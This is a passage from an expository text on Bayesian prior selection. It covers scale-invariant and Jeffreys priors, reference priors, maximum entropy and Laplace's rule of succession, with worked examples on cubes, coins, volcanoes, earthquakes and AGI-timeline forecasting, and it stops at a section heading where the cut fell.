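Symmetry arguments are also useful for positive quantities such as lengths and durations. Suppose that two people know nothing about a length except that it is positive. One measures it as x in some unit, and the other uses a unit k times smaller and gets y = kx. If p is the first person's density, the change-of-variables rule gives the density over y as p(y/k)/k. But the second person knows no more and no less than the first, so they should use the same function p for their own number:

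p(y) = p(y/k) / k

This has to hold for every k. Setting k equal to y gives p(y) = p(1)/y, so the density is proportional to 1/x.

This prior is flat over the logarithm of x. If u = ln x, then dx/du = x, and the density over u is (c/x) × x = c, where c is a constant. The interval from 1 to 2 gets the same weight as that from 10 to 20, since both cover a factor of two. Jeffreys's rule, which is based on the information data are expected to carry, also gives 1/x for many quantities of this kind.

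A change of starting point leads to a different prior. If the second person measures from another zero, so that y = x + b, the same reasoning gives p(y) = p(y − b) for every b, so p must be constant. Someone who doesn't know where a calendar starts should therefore have a flat prior over dates, while someone who doesn't know the unit of time should have a log-uniform prior over the length of a wait. We have to decide which kind of ignorance we have, and Norton would say that this takes knowledge.

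The argument for 1/x has a gap, because it doesn't explain why a flat prior fails the test even though it also stays flat when the units change. A flat weighting in millimetres gives 10 to 20 ten times as much weight as 1 to 2. But 10 to 20 millimetres is 1 to 2 centimetres, so the weight of "1 to 2" depends on the unit, which the derivation rules out. If we required only that the ratios between weights stay the same, a density proportional to any power of x would pass. Jaynes's scale requirement for the chord was this weaker one, which is why it left q open. For cubes with sides between zero and some unstated upper limit, the weaker requirement would allow the answer (1/2)^q for every positive q.

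We can choose between the powers by also requiring the same form of prior for the side and the volume, on the grounds that we know equally little about both. A density proportional to L^(q−1) over the side L becomes one proportional to V^(q/3−1) over the volume V. The two powers are equal only if q = 0, which gives the 1/x prior.

### The cube factory with a log-uniform prior

A cube with side L has face area A = L² and volume V = L³, so ln A = 2 ln L and ln V = 3 ln L. Because these relations are linear, a prior that is flat over ln L is also flat over ln A and ln V. With this prior, someone who measures the cubes and someone who weighs them assign the same probabilities, so the conflict between 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 disappears.

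However, the factory's cubes have sides between 0 and 2 cm, and the 1/x prior can't be normalized on a range that starts at zero. Between 1 and 2 cm its total weight is ln 2, or about 0.69. Between 0 and 1 cm there are infinitely many factors of ten, each with the same weight, so the total is infinite. This makes it an improper prior, a weighting that is not itself a probability distribution. To get a probability we have to add a smallest side s, and the answer is then ln(1/s)/ln(2/s):

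| Smallest side | Smallest volume | Probability that the side is at most 1 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 0.125 cm³ | 50% |
| 0.1 cm | 0.001 cm³ | 77% |
| 0.01 cm | 10⁻⁶ cm³ | 87% |
| 0.001 cm | 10⁻⁹ cm³ | 91% |

The volumes give the same probabilities as the sides. For example, with a smallest volume of 0.001 cm³, the probability is ln(1,000)/ln(8,000), or again 77%. The disagreement is now about the size of the smallest cube, which matters much more than it did under a flat prior. With a flat prior over the side, reducing the smallest side from 0.1 cm to 0.001 cm raises the probability only from 47% to 50%.

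A lower limit that certainly holds may still be a bad choice. No iron cube can be smaller than an iron atom, which is about 0.25 nanometres across. Using this as the smallest side gives a 96% probability that the cube is no more than 1 cm wide, with most of that probability on cubes too small to see. Anyone who finds this absurd is drawing on knowledge about factories and should choose a limit that reflects it.

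The log-uniform prior also removes the conflict only between quantities that are powers or multiples of each other. In von Mises's mixture of wine and water, a log-uniform prior over the ratio of wine to water, or of water to wine, gives a probability of 82% that there is at most twice as much wine as water. But wine's share of the total is not a power or multiple of either ratio, and a log-uniform prior over that share gives 89%. A log-uniform prior over water's share gives 74%.

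Jaynes did not claim to have solved the wine and water problem. He considered a version in which at least half of the mixture is wine and we want the probability that at least three quarters is. A flat prior over wine's share gives 1/2, and a flat prior over the ratio of water to wine gives 1/3. He suggested that the problem leaves so much unstated that no distribution can satisfy all the resulting symmetries, so it may be overdetermined.

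### Choosing the end points

If a forecaster doesn't know even the rough size of a quantity, scale invariance is a reason to use a log-uniform prior. With that prior, it doesn't matter whether the forecaster works with the quantity, its square or its reciprocal. The forecaster must still supply both ends of the range. If these are a and b, the probability that the quantity is below m is ln(m/a)/ln(b/a).

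Suppose a forecaster puts a log-uniform prior on the training compute needed for some AI ability, starting at 10²⁶ FLOP. If the upper limit is 10³⁶ FLOP, the range covers ten orders of magnitude, and the probability that 10²⁸ FLOP is enough is 2/10, or 20%. If the upper limit is 10⁴⁶ FLOP, that probability is 10%.

The cube problem gave an upper limit but no lower one. For compute, the lower limit is usually easier to set, because developers know how much they have already used without getting the ability. The upper limit needs a separate argument about the most computation the ability could require.

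## Jeffreys priors and reference priors

The British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a more general rule in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems* (1946). He derived the prior from the experiment that would supply the data, rather than from symmetries in the problem. His rule gives more weight to values of the unknown that the experiment can easily distinguish, and it gives matching answers in every parameterization.

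### Likelihood and Fisher information

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, treated as a function of the unknown quantity. Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ, and ten tosses give seven heads in a particular order. The likelihood is θ⁷(1 − θ)³, which is highest at θ = 0.7. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that it totals 1. The result is the posterior, the probability distribution after taking the data into account.

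Before tossing the coin, we can ask how much the tosses will help us to distinguish one value of θ from the next. They help a lot if a small change in θ makes a large difference to the logarithm of the likelihood. The slope of this logarithm depends on the data and may be positive or negative, so we square it and average over the data that θ would produce. This average is the Fisher information:

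I(θ) = average of (d ln p(x|θ) / dθ)²

Here p(x|θ) is the probability, or the probability density, of the data x if the unknown has the value θ. For a single toss, the slope is 1/θ after a head and −1/(1 − θ) after a tail. Heads have probability θ and tails 1 − θ, so

I(θ) = θ × 1/θ² + (1 − θ) × 1/(1 − θ)² = 1/(θ(1 − θ))

The Fisher information I from one toss is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 for a coin with θ = 0.01. Each toss adds the same amount, so after n tosses the typical error in an estimate of θ is about 1/√(nI). After 10,000 tosses, the error is about 0.005 for the fair coin and 0.001 for the other.

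### The rule and its proof

Jeffreys's rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information:

p(θ) ∝ √I(θ)

The typical error in estimating θ is proportional to 1/√I, so √I measures how many distinguishable values fit into a unit of θ. The Jeffreys prior gives two intervals equal probability if the experiment can distinguish equally many values in each. Lecture notes from Duke University therefore describe the prior as uniform under a geometry in which distance is not ordinary length.

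To see why the rule gives matching answers, let φ be another description of the same unknown, such as its square or its logarithm. By the chain rule,

d ln p / dφ = (d ln p / dθ) × (dθ/dφ)

The factor dθ/dφ doesn't depend on the data. Squaring both sides and averaging over the data gives I(φ) = I(θ)(dθ/dφ)², and taking square roots gives

√I(φ) = √I(θ) |dθ/dφ|

This is the change-of-variables rule, so Jeffreys's rule gives equivalent priors for θ and φ, which the principle of indifference does not guarantee.

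Kass and Wasserman (1996) note in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* that other rules for constructing priors also pass this test.

### A coin's bias, as a probability and as odds

For the coin, √I(θ) is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). The area under this curve is π, so the prior is

p(θ) = 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ)))

This is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. Its density is lowest at θ = 1/2 and rises without limit as θ approaches 0 or 1. The probability that θ is below 0.1 is 20%, compared with 10% under a flat prior.

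Now describe the same coin by its odds, r = θ/(1 − θ). A head has probability r/(1 + r) and a tail 1/(1 + r), so the slopes of the log-likelihood are 1/(r(1 + r)) and −1/(1 + r). Squaring and averaging them gives I(r) = 1/(r(1 + r)²), so Jeffreys's rule gives the density

p(r) = 1/(π√r(1 + r))

θ is below 0.1 exactly when r is below 1/9, and the area under this density up to 1/9 is again 20%. Someone who works with odds therefore agrees with someone who works with probabilities.

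The choice between Beta(1/2, 1/2) and a flat prior matters little after many heads and many tails. Liu (2026), in *Inferential Models*, points out that the resulting intervals for θ differ most when almost all the tosses have landed heads or almost all have landed tails. Forecasters of an event that has never happened face the same situation, because every observation so far is equivalent to tails.

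### Scales and rates

A scale parameter, such as the standard deviation σ of measurement errors, stretches or shrinks all the data in proportion. If an error is x = σz, where z has a fixed distribution, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to σ is some function of z divided by σ. The Fisher information is therefore a constant divided by σ² (the constant is 2 for normally distributed errors), and the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/σ, the same prior that scale invariance gave.

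Suppose that a volcano erupts at an unknown average rate of λ per year, and that the eruptions are independent. One way to learn about λ is to watch for a fixed time T and count the eruptions, n. The log-likelihood is then n ln λ − λT plus a constant, and its slope is (n − λT)/λ. The Fisher information is the variance of this slope. Since the count has variance λT, the information is λT/λ² = T/λ. The Jeffreys prior is therefore proportional to λ^(−1/2), whatever the value of T.

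Another way is to watch until the first eruption and record the waiting time t. The log-likelihood is then ln λ − λt, with slope 1/λ − t. The variance of t is 1/λ², so the Fisher information is also 1/λ², and the Jeffreys prior is 1/λ.

Suppose we also know that the rate lies between 0.01 and 1 per year. The priors are then as follows:

| Prior | Flat over | Probability that the rate is below 0.1 per year |
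|---|---|---|
| Uniform | λ | 9% |
| Jeffreys, watching for a fixed time | √λ | 24% |
| Jeffreys, watching until the first eruption | ln λ | 50% |

The two Jeffreys priors differ because watching for a fixed time is a poor way to distinguish low rates. When the rate is low, the watch usually ends with no eruptions. Someone who instead waits for an eruption always sees one, and can estimate a low rate as accurately, in percentage terms, as a high one.

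People who test automated cars have to choose between such priors. Counting accidents over a fixed distance is like counting eruptions over a fixed time, so Jeffreys's rule gives λ^(−1/2) for the accident rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) objects that this prior has relatively more density near zero than a flat one, contrary to the principle of indifference, and recommends the flat prior until there is an accepted standard. After d kilometres without an accident, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3.0/d with the flat prior and 1.9/d with the Jeffreys prior, so establishing the same limit takes 56% more driving with the flat prior. But the objection depends on applying the principle to accidents per kilometre. A prior flat over kilometres per accident would favour low rates even more than Jeffreys's does.

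### The conflict with the likelihood principle

A Jeffreys prior depends on the experiment as well as on the unknown quantity, so two experiments that produce the same data can lead to different conclusions. Suppose two people watch the volcano. One plans to watch for 20 years, and the other to stop at the first eruption. The first eruption comes at the end of year 20, so both stop at the same moment with the same record.

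The two people differ only in what they would have done if the volcano had behaved differently, and their likelihoods are both proportional to λe^(−20λ). With the prior λ^(−1/2), the first person's posterior mean for the rate is 0.075 per year. The second person uses the prior 1/λ and gets 0.05. The first gives a 26% probability that the rate is above 0.1 per year, and the second gives 14%.

Jeffreys's rule conflicts with the likelihood principle, which requires the same conclusions from any two experiments whose likelihoods are proportional. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) presents the principle as a natural consequence of Bayesian reasoning, where conclusions depend only on the prior and the data actually observed. The rule for stopping an experiment should therefore make no difference, provided it doesn't depend on the unknown quantity. A Bayesian satisfies the principle automatically by choosing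 a prior for λ and keeping it. Jeffreys's rule violates the principle because it uses the Fisher information, which is an average over all the data the experiment could have produced.

Not everyone regards this as a fault. *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025) argues that a statistician who is confident about the stopping rule need not give up precision to satisfy the likelihood principle. Kass and Wasserman mention another defence, that the choice of experiment may carry information. For example, a geologist who plans to wait for an eruption presumably doesn't expect to wait 10,000 years. This is a good reason to adjust the prior, but the size of the adjustment should depend on what the geologist knows, which Jeffreys's formula doesn't take into account.

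The order of the data can matter too. Kass and Wasserman consider someone who tosses a coin a fixed number of times and then keeps tossing until the next head. Suppose the first ten tosses give three heads and the next head takes four more tosses. Updating the Jeffreys prior for ten tosses on all 14 results gives a posterior mean of 0.30 for θ. If the tossing until a head had come first, one would start from the Jeffreys prior for that part instead, and the same 14 results would give 0.28.

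In Liu's more extreme example, the unknown is the correlation ρ between two measurements. Both the sums and the differences of the paired measurements carry information about ρ. Jeffreys's rule gives the prior 1/(1 + ρ) if the sums arrive first, 1/(1 − ρ) if the differences arrive first, and √(1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²) if both arrive together. The first prior favours correlations near −1 and the second favours correlations near +1, even though prior knowledge about ρ is the same in all three cases.

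### Bernardo's reference priors

In 1979 the statistician José-Miguel Bernardo proposed choosing the prior that maximizes the information one expects to gain from the data. This gain is the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior density, averaged over the posterior, and it is zero if the data leave the prior unchanged. Before the experiment, one can calculate the expected gain by averaging over possible data, weighted by their probability under the prior.

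Maximizing the expected information gain from a single experiment gives strange priors. For one toss of a coin, the best prior gives probability 1/2 each to θ = 0 and θ = 1. The toss then reveals θ exactly, but the prior has excluded every coin that can land either way. Bernardo therefore imagined repeating the experiment n times and letting n grow without limit. Because the gain also grows without limit, he found the best prior for each n and used the limit of the resulting posteriors to define the reference prior. *The formal definition of reference priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) later gave a rigorous general definition.

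With one unknown and a smooth likelihood, the reference prior is the Jeffreys prior. For large n, the expected gain is approximately

½ ln(n/2πe) + ∫ p(θ) ln(√I(θ)/p(θ)) dθ

The choice of prior affects only the second term. This term increases when the prior favours values with high Fisher information, where the data will determine θ most precisely, but decreases when the prior concentrates on a few values, because that leaves little to learn. It is largest when p(θ) is proportional to √I(θ).

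This gives Jeffreys's rule a second justification, although the reference prior still depends on the experiment. The reference prior is "least informative" in the sense that the data are expected to add as much information to it as possible.

Reference priors are often hard to derive by hand. In *Variational inference for approximate reference priors using neural networks*, Baillie and Van Biesbroeck (2025) train a neural network to approximate them. Their method also accepts constraints that keep the prior proper. It makes reference priors available for more models, but the user must still specify the model and the constraints.

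### Several unknowns at once

With several unknown parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix, and Jeffreys's general rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of its determinant. This prior still gives the same answers in every parameterization, but they can be badly wrong.

A famous case comes from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott. Suppose a laboratory weighs each of n objects twice on the same balance. Every object has its own unknown weight, and the errors are normally distributed with an unknown standard deviation σ. The laboratory wants to estimate σ², the variance of the errors.

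Suppose n objects are each weighed twice, with independent normal errors of unknown variance σ². Let s² be the sum of the squared deviations of the readings from their object's average. Each pair of readings contributes σ² to this sum on average, so s²/n is a good estimate of σ². But the Jeffreys prior for all n + 1 unknowns is proportional to 1/σ^(n+1), because each unknown weight adds a factor of 1/σ. The posterior mean of σ² is then s²/(2n − 2), which approaches half the true value as n grows. If the true variance is 4, the posterior mean is about 2 with 1,000 objects, and weighing more objects doesn't bring it closer to 4.

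Jeffreys knew of a related problem with his general rule. For a single mean and standard deviation σ, the rule gives the prior 1/σ² instead of the usual 1/σ. With more means, it implies that estimating ten means from 30 observations leaves no more uncertainty about each than estimating one mean from 30. He found this unacceptable and recommended treating means separately from the other unknowns, which restores 1/σ.

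Bernardo's method deals with the problem by separating the unknown of interest from the nuisance parameters, which affect the data but are not what the laboratory wants to learn. In the weighing example, σ is the unknown of interest and the weights are nuisance parameters. The method first finds a reference prior for the weights with σ held fixed. It then averages over the weights, which leaves a model with σ as the only unknown, and finds the reference prior for that model, which is 1/σ. The posterior average becomes s²/(n − 2), which approaches the true variance.

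When there are more than two groups of unknowns, the statistician has to rank them by importance, and different rankings generally give different priors. Two people with the same data and the same lack of knowledge may therefore use different priors because they are asking different questions. This is hard to accept if the prior is supposed to describe what they know, but easier to accept if it is a tool for getting reliable answers to a particular question.

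In *Alleviating prior dependencies for DESI DR1 clustering fits through reparameterization*, Bonici, Paradiso and colleagues (2026) analyse a large galaxy survey using a model with many nuisance parameters. The standard priors on those parameters had shifted the estimates of the universe's expansion rate and of dark energy several standard deviations away from the best fit. Using a Jeffreys prior on them instead brought the estimates back, but it left too much probability on extreme densities of dark matter. Bonici and colleagues therefore prefer to combine the Jeffreys prior with the original bell-shaped priors.

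### Maximum entropy and its base measure

Jaynes championed another rule, choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit what we know. For a finite number of cases with probabilities pᵢ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. If we know only what the possible cases are, the entropy is greatest when they are equally probable.

The obvious formula for the entropy of a continuous quantity is −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx, but its value depends on the parameterization. Maximizing it gives a flat prior over the side of a cube if x is the side, and over the volume if x is the volume. In the cube factory, these two priors again give the conflicting answers of 1/2 and 1/8.

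The usual remedy is to measure entropy relative to a base measure m(x), a weighting that states in advance which ranges count as equally large:

−∫ p(x) ln(p(x)/m(x)) dx

The entropy of p relative to a base measure m is the same in every parameterization, provided that we convert m along with p. But if we have no other information, the distribution that maximizes this entropy is m itself. Kass and Wasserman call the solution "rather circular", since choosing a base measure is almost as hard as choosing a prior. Jaynes proposed finding m from symmetries, so any difficulty in deciding which symmetries apply is also a difficulty for this method.

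Adding information doesn't remove the dependence on parameterization. Suppose we know that a wait has an expected length of ten years. If the base measure is flat over the length t, maximum entropy gives a probability of about 10% that the wait ends within a year. If it is flat over √t, the probability is about 25%.

*Bayesimax Theory* (Vangala, 2025) proposes choosing the prior that maximizes the average entropy remaining after the data arrive. This rule favours priors from which one expects to learn little, and Vangala describes it as "diametrically opposed" to Jeffreys's criterion. With large samples, it moves probability to the values with the lowest Fisher information. For a coin's bias θ, the Fisher information is lowest at θ = 1/2, where the Jeffreys prior has its lowest density, so the rule pushes probability towards the middle. But if the rule is applied to the log-odds, ln(θ/(1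 − θ)), it pushes probability towards the extremes, because the Fisher information is then θ(1 − θ), which is lowest near θ = 0 and θ = 1.

### Strong data, weak data and conventions

Jeffreys came to think that several ways of choosing a prior might be equally good, and that scientists could settle on one by international agreement, as they do with units of measurement. Kass and Wasserman take a similar view and compare such priors to the default options in a computer program. They consider Jeffreys's rules reasonable when there are plenty of data, but warn that trusting any default is dangerous when the sample is small compared with the number of unknowns.

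A recent study of dark energy shows how the same data can outweigh the prior for one question but not for another. *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior* (Layton, Hall and Robertson, 2026) compares a model in which dark energy changes over time with the standard model, in which it is constant. Replacing flat priors with a Jeffreys prior hardly changed the estimates of how dark energy evolves. But in one combination of data sets, it reversed the conclusion about whether dark energy evolves. Starting from even odds, the flat priors gave odds of about 38 to 1 in favour of change, while the Jeffreys prior gave about 250 to 1 against it.

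This happens because the Jeffreys prior gives the most weight to kinds of dark energy that would have altered the observations drastically. The observations rule these out, so the evolving model as a whole looks like a poor predictor. One advantage of the Jeffreys prior is that the result depends less on the limits of the range than it does with flat priors. When Layton and colleagues halved the ranges of the two dark-energy parameters, the support for the evolving model changed by a factor of about 4 with flat priors and 1.1 with the Jeffreys prior. They describe the Jeffreys prior as an alternative for their particular data, not a universal prior.

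Statisticians have not reached the agreement Jeffreys hoped for. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review, finds no consensus on which default priors are right, or on whether any of them are.

### A threshold with no repeatable experiment

Suppose the unknown is C, the training compute needed for human-level AI. Jeffreys's rule requires a likelihood, which is the probability of some data given each value of C. The obvious experiment is to train a model with compute x and see whether it reaches human level. If C is a sharp threshold, the run succeeds when x is at least C and fails otherwise. The likelihood is then flat in C except for a jump between 0 and 1 at C = x, so there is no usable Fisher information and the rule gives no prior.

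We could make the likelihood smooth by letting a project's chance of success rise gradually from 0 to 1 as x/C increases, where x is its compute and C is the compute that gives an even chance of success. A run with compute x is then a single toss of a coin with unknown bias. The Jeffreys prior for the bias is Beta(1/2, 1/2), which is symmetric around 1/2, so under the matching prior C is equally likely to be above or below x. A laboratory planning a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore assign a probability of 50% to C being below 10²⁷ FLOP, while one planning a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would assign 50% to C being below 10³⁰ FLOP. But the size of the next run is not evidence of how hard the problem is, unless the people who chose it already knew something about that.

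We could instead imagine many separate projects, each reporting exactly how much compute it needed. If their results differ from C by random factors, such as two or three times more or less, then C is a scale parameter and the Jeffreys prior is log-uniform. If they differ by random amounts of FLOP that don't depend on C, the prior is uniform. The choice of prior now depends on how we think projects would vary. This is some progress, because random factors seem much more plausible for a quantity that could span many orders of magnitude. But it is a judgement about AI projects, and the forecaster still has to choose the ends of the range.

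Using a reference prior also requires someone to decide what counts as a repetition. Kass and Wasserman discuss a series in which each value is ρ times the previous one plus random noise. If one imagines many separate series of the same length, the method gives the Jeffreys prior, which depends on that length. If one imagines a single series that keeps getting longer, and the allowed range of ρ extends beyond −1 or 1, the method puts all the probability on the ends of the range. The history of AI is also a single series, and nothing in it determines which kind of repetition to imagine.

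Liu recommends using a prior only when it expresses real knowledge, and otherwise reporting how strongly the data support a claim and how far they leave it open, without combining the two into a single probability. However, Liu's method also starts from a model of how the data arise, so it needs the same missing experiment. Forecasters can assume one, for example by treating each year of AI research as a trial with an unknown chance of success.

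## Laplace's rule and the length of a trial

Laplace's rule of succession uses the number of trials and successes so far to calculate the chance of success on the next trial. If we treat each year of AI research as a trial, we can use the rule to forecast AI with very little information. A trial can be any unit of time or effort that could have produced the event, and because the rule starts from a flat prior, the forecast depends on which unit we choose.

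### The rule of succession

Suppose that the trials are independent and each has the same unknown chance p of success. Laplace gave p a flat prior between 0 and 1. After n failures and no successes, the likelihood is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the posterior density is proportional to it. The probability that the next trial succeeds is the average of p over this posterior:

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

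Integrated from 0 to 1, the upper integral is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) and the lower one is 1/(n + 1). Zabell (1989) gives a similar calculation for the case where s of the n trials succeeded, and the probability that the next trial succeeds is then (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the success rate we would get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Forecasters call these two additions virtual observations.

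Laplace's example was the sunrise. Under his rule, if the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, the chance that it won't rise tomorrow is 1 in 1,826,215. Many critics called this absurd. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* notes that they ignored Laplace's explanation that anyone who knows what causes day and night should be far more confident that the sun will rise.

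The rule also covers a run of trials. After n failures, the probability that the next k trials all fail is

(n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

This is 1/2 when k = n + 1, so an event that hasn't happened in n trials has an even chance of not happening in any of the next n + 1. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes an example from the mathematician Augustus De Morgan. If 100 instances have all been alike, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all being like them. De Morgan admitted that this conflicts with our usual expectations, but explained that those expectations rest on more than the record of past instances.

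### Sixty-four years without AGI

Tom Davidson applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research is usually said to have begun at Dartmouth in 1956. Counting each year as a trial gives 64 failures by 2020 and 16 more trials by the end of 2036. The chance of AGI in those 16 years is

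1 − 65/81 = 16/81 ≈ 20%

This illustrates the method and is not a current estimate. It uses no information about AI except that nobody had built AGI by 2020, and Davidson himself later criticized it.

Davidson's main objection is that the rule assigns a probability of 1/2 to success on the first trial. A forecaster who used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. His later post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* applies the rule to the Gherkin, a London skyscraper completed in 2003, and shows that the rule would have given it a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year.

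The early forecasts also depend on the length of a trial. The chance of AGI within the first ten years is 91% with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials, and 99% with one-month trials.

A prior that is flat for one trial length is not flat for another, because of the change-of-variables rule. If p is the chance of success in one year, the chance of at least one success in two years is q = 1 − (1 − p)². A flat prior over q has density 2(1 − p) over p, which puts more weight on low yearly chances. A flat prior over the monthly chance puts more weight on high yearly chances, and gives a 94% probability that the yearly chance is above 1/2.

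We can put the length of a trial into the formula. If a trial lasts d years and there has been no success in T years, the probability of no success in the next t years is

(T + d)/(T + t + d)

The rule therefore treats the record as if it began after d extra years of failure, where d is the length of a trial. At the start, when T = 0, the probability of no success within t years is d/(t + d), which is 1/2 when t = d. Choosing the length of a trial therefore also sets the median waiting time. Someone who uses one-year trials only for convenience still assumes that AGI was as likely as not to arrive within the first year.

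| Length of a trial | Chance of AGI within 10 years, at the start | Chance of AGI within 16 years, after 64 years without it |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83% | 19.5% |
| One year | 91% | 19.8% |
| One month | 99% | 20.0% |

After 64 years, the length of a trial hardly matters, because d is small compared with T. But this agreement doesn't make 20% a good forecast, since all three rows are based on priors that made AGI likely within a couple of years of the start.

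Davidson instead chooses the first-trial probability directly, by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies. He favours a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, which gives about a 1% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036. A first-year chance of 1/300 gives 4% and corresponds to d = 299 years in the formula. Someone who counts in months has to choose a correspondingly lower chance for the first month, so the length of a trial no longer affects the forecast. Davidson's forecasts with trials based on researchers' work and compute mostly give higher probabilities.

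Laplace's rule also assigns zero probability to AGI never arriving. In 1932, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed assigning a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that a pattern has no exceptions, and using a flat prior only if that hypothesis is false. Wagenmakers and colleagues show that n instances without an exception raise this probability to (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 64 yearly trials without AGI, the probability that it never arrives would be 65/66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 0.3%.

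Even if "never" started with a probability of 10%, it would rise to 88%. The flat prior gave AGI a 98% chance of arriving within the first 64 years, so its failure to arrive is strong evidence for "never". With a first-year chance of 1/300, the same 10% would rise only to 12%.

### A decade without earthquakes

The length of a trial matters more when the record is short. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists, Ada and Byron, estimating the chance that a region with no earthquakes in the past ten years will have none in the next ten. Ada treats the past decade as one trial and gets 2/3. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%.

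Sevilla and Erdil solve this problem by treating time as continuous. As the trials become shorter, d approaches zero, and the probability of no event in the next t years becomes

T/(T + t) = (1 + t/T)^(−1)

For the seismologists, this formula gives 1/2. It depends only on the ratio of t to T, so the result is the same in years, months or days. Sevilla and Erdil get the same formula from a simplified version of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that gives shorter computer programs a higher prior probability.

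Early in a project, the new formula overstates the chance of success even more than the original rule does. For a project that has gone one month without success, it gives a 92% chance of success in the following 11 months. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the forecast covers a much longer period than the record, and say it gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

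### Three priors on the rate

In continuous time, the unknown is the average rate of events, λ, as with the volcano. If each trial has a very short length d, its chance of success is approximately λd, so a flat prior over that chance becomes a flat prior over λ. When there have been no events, this flat prior gives Sevilla and Erdil's formula. But Jeffreys's rule gives a prior proportional to λ^(−1/2) for a fixed observation period, and scale invariance gives one proportional to 1/λ.

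All three priors have the form λ^(α−1), where α is 1 for the flat prior, 1/2 for the Jeffreys prior and 0 for 1/λ. After S events in T years, the posterior density is proportional to λ^(S+α−1) e^(−λT). At a given rate, the chance of no event in the next t years is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the posterior gives

(1 + t/T)^(−(S+α))

So α acts like extra events added to the observed count. In *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference*, Barentsen, Arlt and Fröhlich (2011) use the same family of priors to estimate hourly meteor rates. If an observer sees no meteors in five minutes, the flat prior gives an estimate of 12 per hour, the Jeffreys prior gives 6, and 1/λ gives zero. They recommend the Jeffreys prior because they think the flat prior probably overestimates the rate and 1/λ probably underestimates it.

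For AGI in 2020, S = 0, T = 64 and t = 16, so the chance of no AGI by 2036 is 0.8^α. The flat prior therefore gives a 20% chance of AGI by then, and the Jeffreys prior gives about 11%.

With the 1/λ prior, the formula gives a zero chance of AGI over any future period. This answer isn't usable because the posterior is still improper, with infinite weight near λ = 0. We could exclude rates below some limit, but the forecast would then depend on that limit. The chance of AGI in the 16 years is 9% if the lowest allowed rate is one event per 1,000 years, and 2.5% if it is one per million years. Sevilla and Erdil instead add one virtual success, which has the same effect as replacing 1/λ with the flat prior.

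The flat prior gives the same forecasts whether we measure time in months or years, and so do the Jeffreys prior and every other prior in this family with a positive α. Converting years to months only multiplies each density by a constant, which cancels out in Bayes' rule. Requiring forecasts to be independent of units therefore doesn't select one prior, and by choosing α we can get any probability of AGI between 0 and 1.

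### Earthquakes in Chile

The choice of prior matters less once there have been several events. In July 2022, Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance that Chile would have another earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030. They started the record at the 2010 earthquake but didn't count it, because a record that starts with an earthquake is certain to contain one. That left two earthquakes in 12 years, one in 2014 and one in 2015. The 1/λ prior gave a 62% chance of another, and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gave 76%.

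They then used a longer record, which started with an earthquake in 1906 and contained 13 more. The 1/λ prior gave 56%, and Laplace's rule gave about 60%. The difference fell from 14 percentage points to 5. However, they used yearly trials for the longer record, so part of the change could come from the length of a trial. Comparing the three priors in continuous time avoids this problem:

| Record | Forecast period | Flat | λ^(−1/2) | 1/λ |
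|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI in 64 years | 16 years | 20% | 11% | No usable answer |
| 2 earthquakes in 12 years | 7.5 years | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| 13 earthquakes in 116.5 years | 7.5 years | 58% | 57% | 56% |

The percentages are the chances of at least one event in the forecast period. Changing from the 1/λ prior to the flat prior adds one to the number of events, which makes little difference when there have been 13 events but a large difference when there have been none.

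A longer wait doesn't remove the effect of the prior if the event has never happened. After 640 years without AGI, the chance of it in the next 16 years would be 2.4% with the flat prior and 1.2% with the Jeffreys prior. Both are much lower than after 64 years, but the flat prior still gives about twice the chance that the Jeffreys prior does.

A record without events provides little evidence about which low rate is correct. If AGI arrives at an average rate of once in 10,000 years, the chance of 64 years without it is 99.4%. If the rate is once in a million years, the chance is 99.99%. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, discuss the general problem that evidence can't change the ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities if both make the evidence equally probable. The record makes high rates unlikely, but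 the relative probabilities of low rates come almost entirely from the prior.

Doctors face the same difficulty with rare side effects. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The 95% upper limit on the risk is 1.8% with a flat prior and 0.11% with a prior based on the known risk of an older agent. Winkler and colleagues recommend using such prior knowledge, because the usual default priors disagree in these cases and give too much probability to very high risks. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, prefer the flat prior among the defaults.

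### When the chance of success changes

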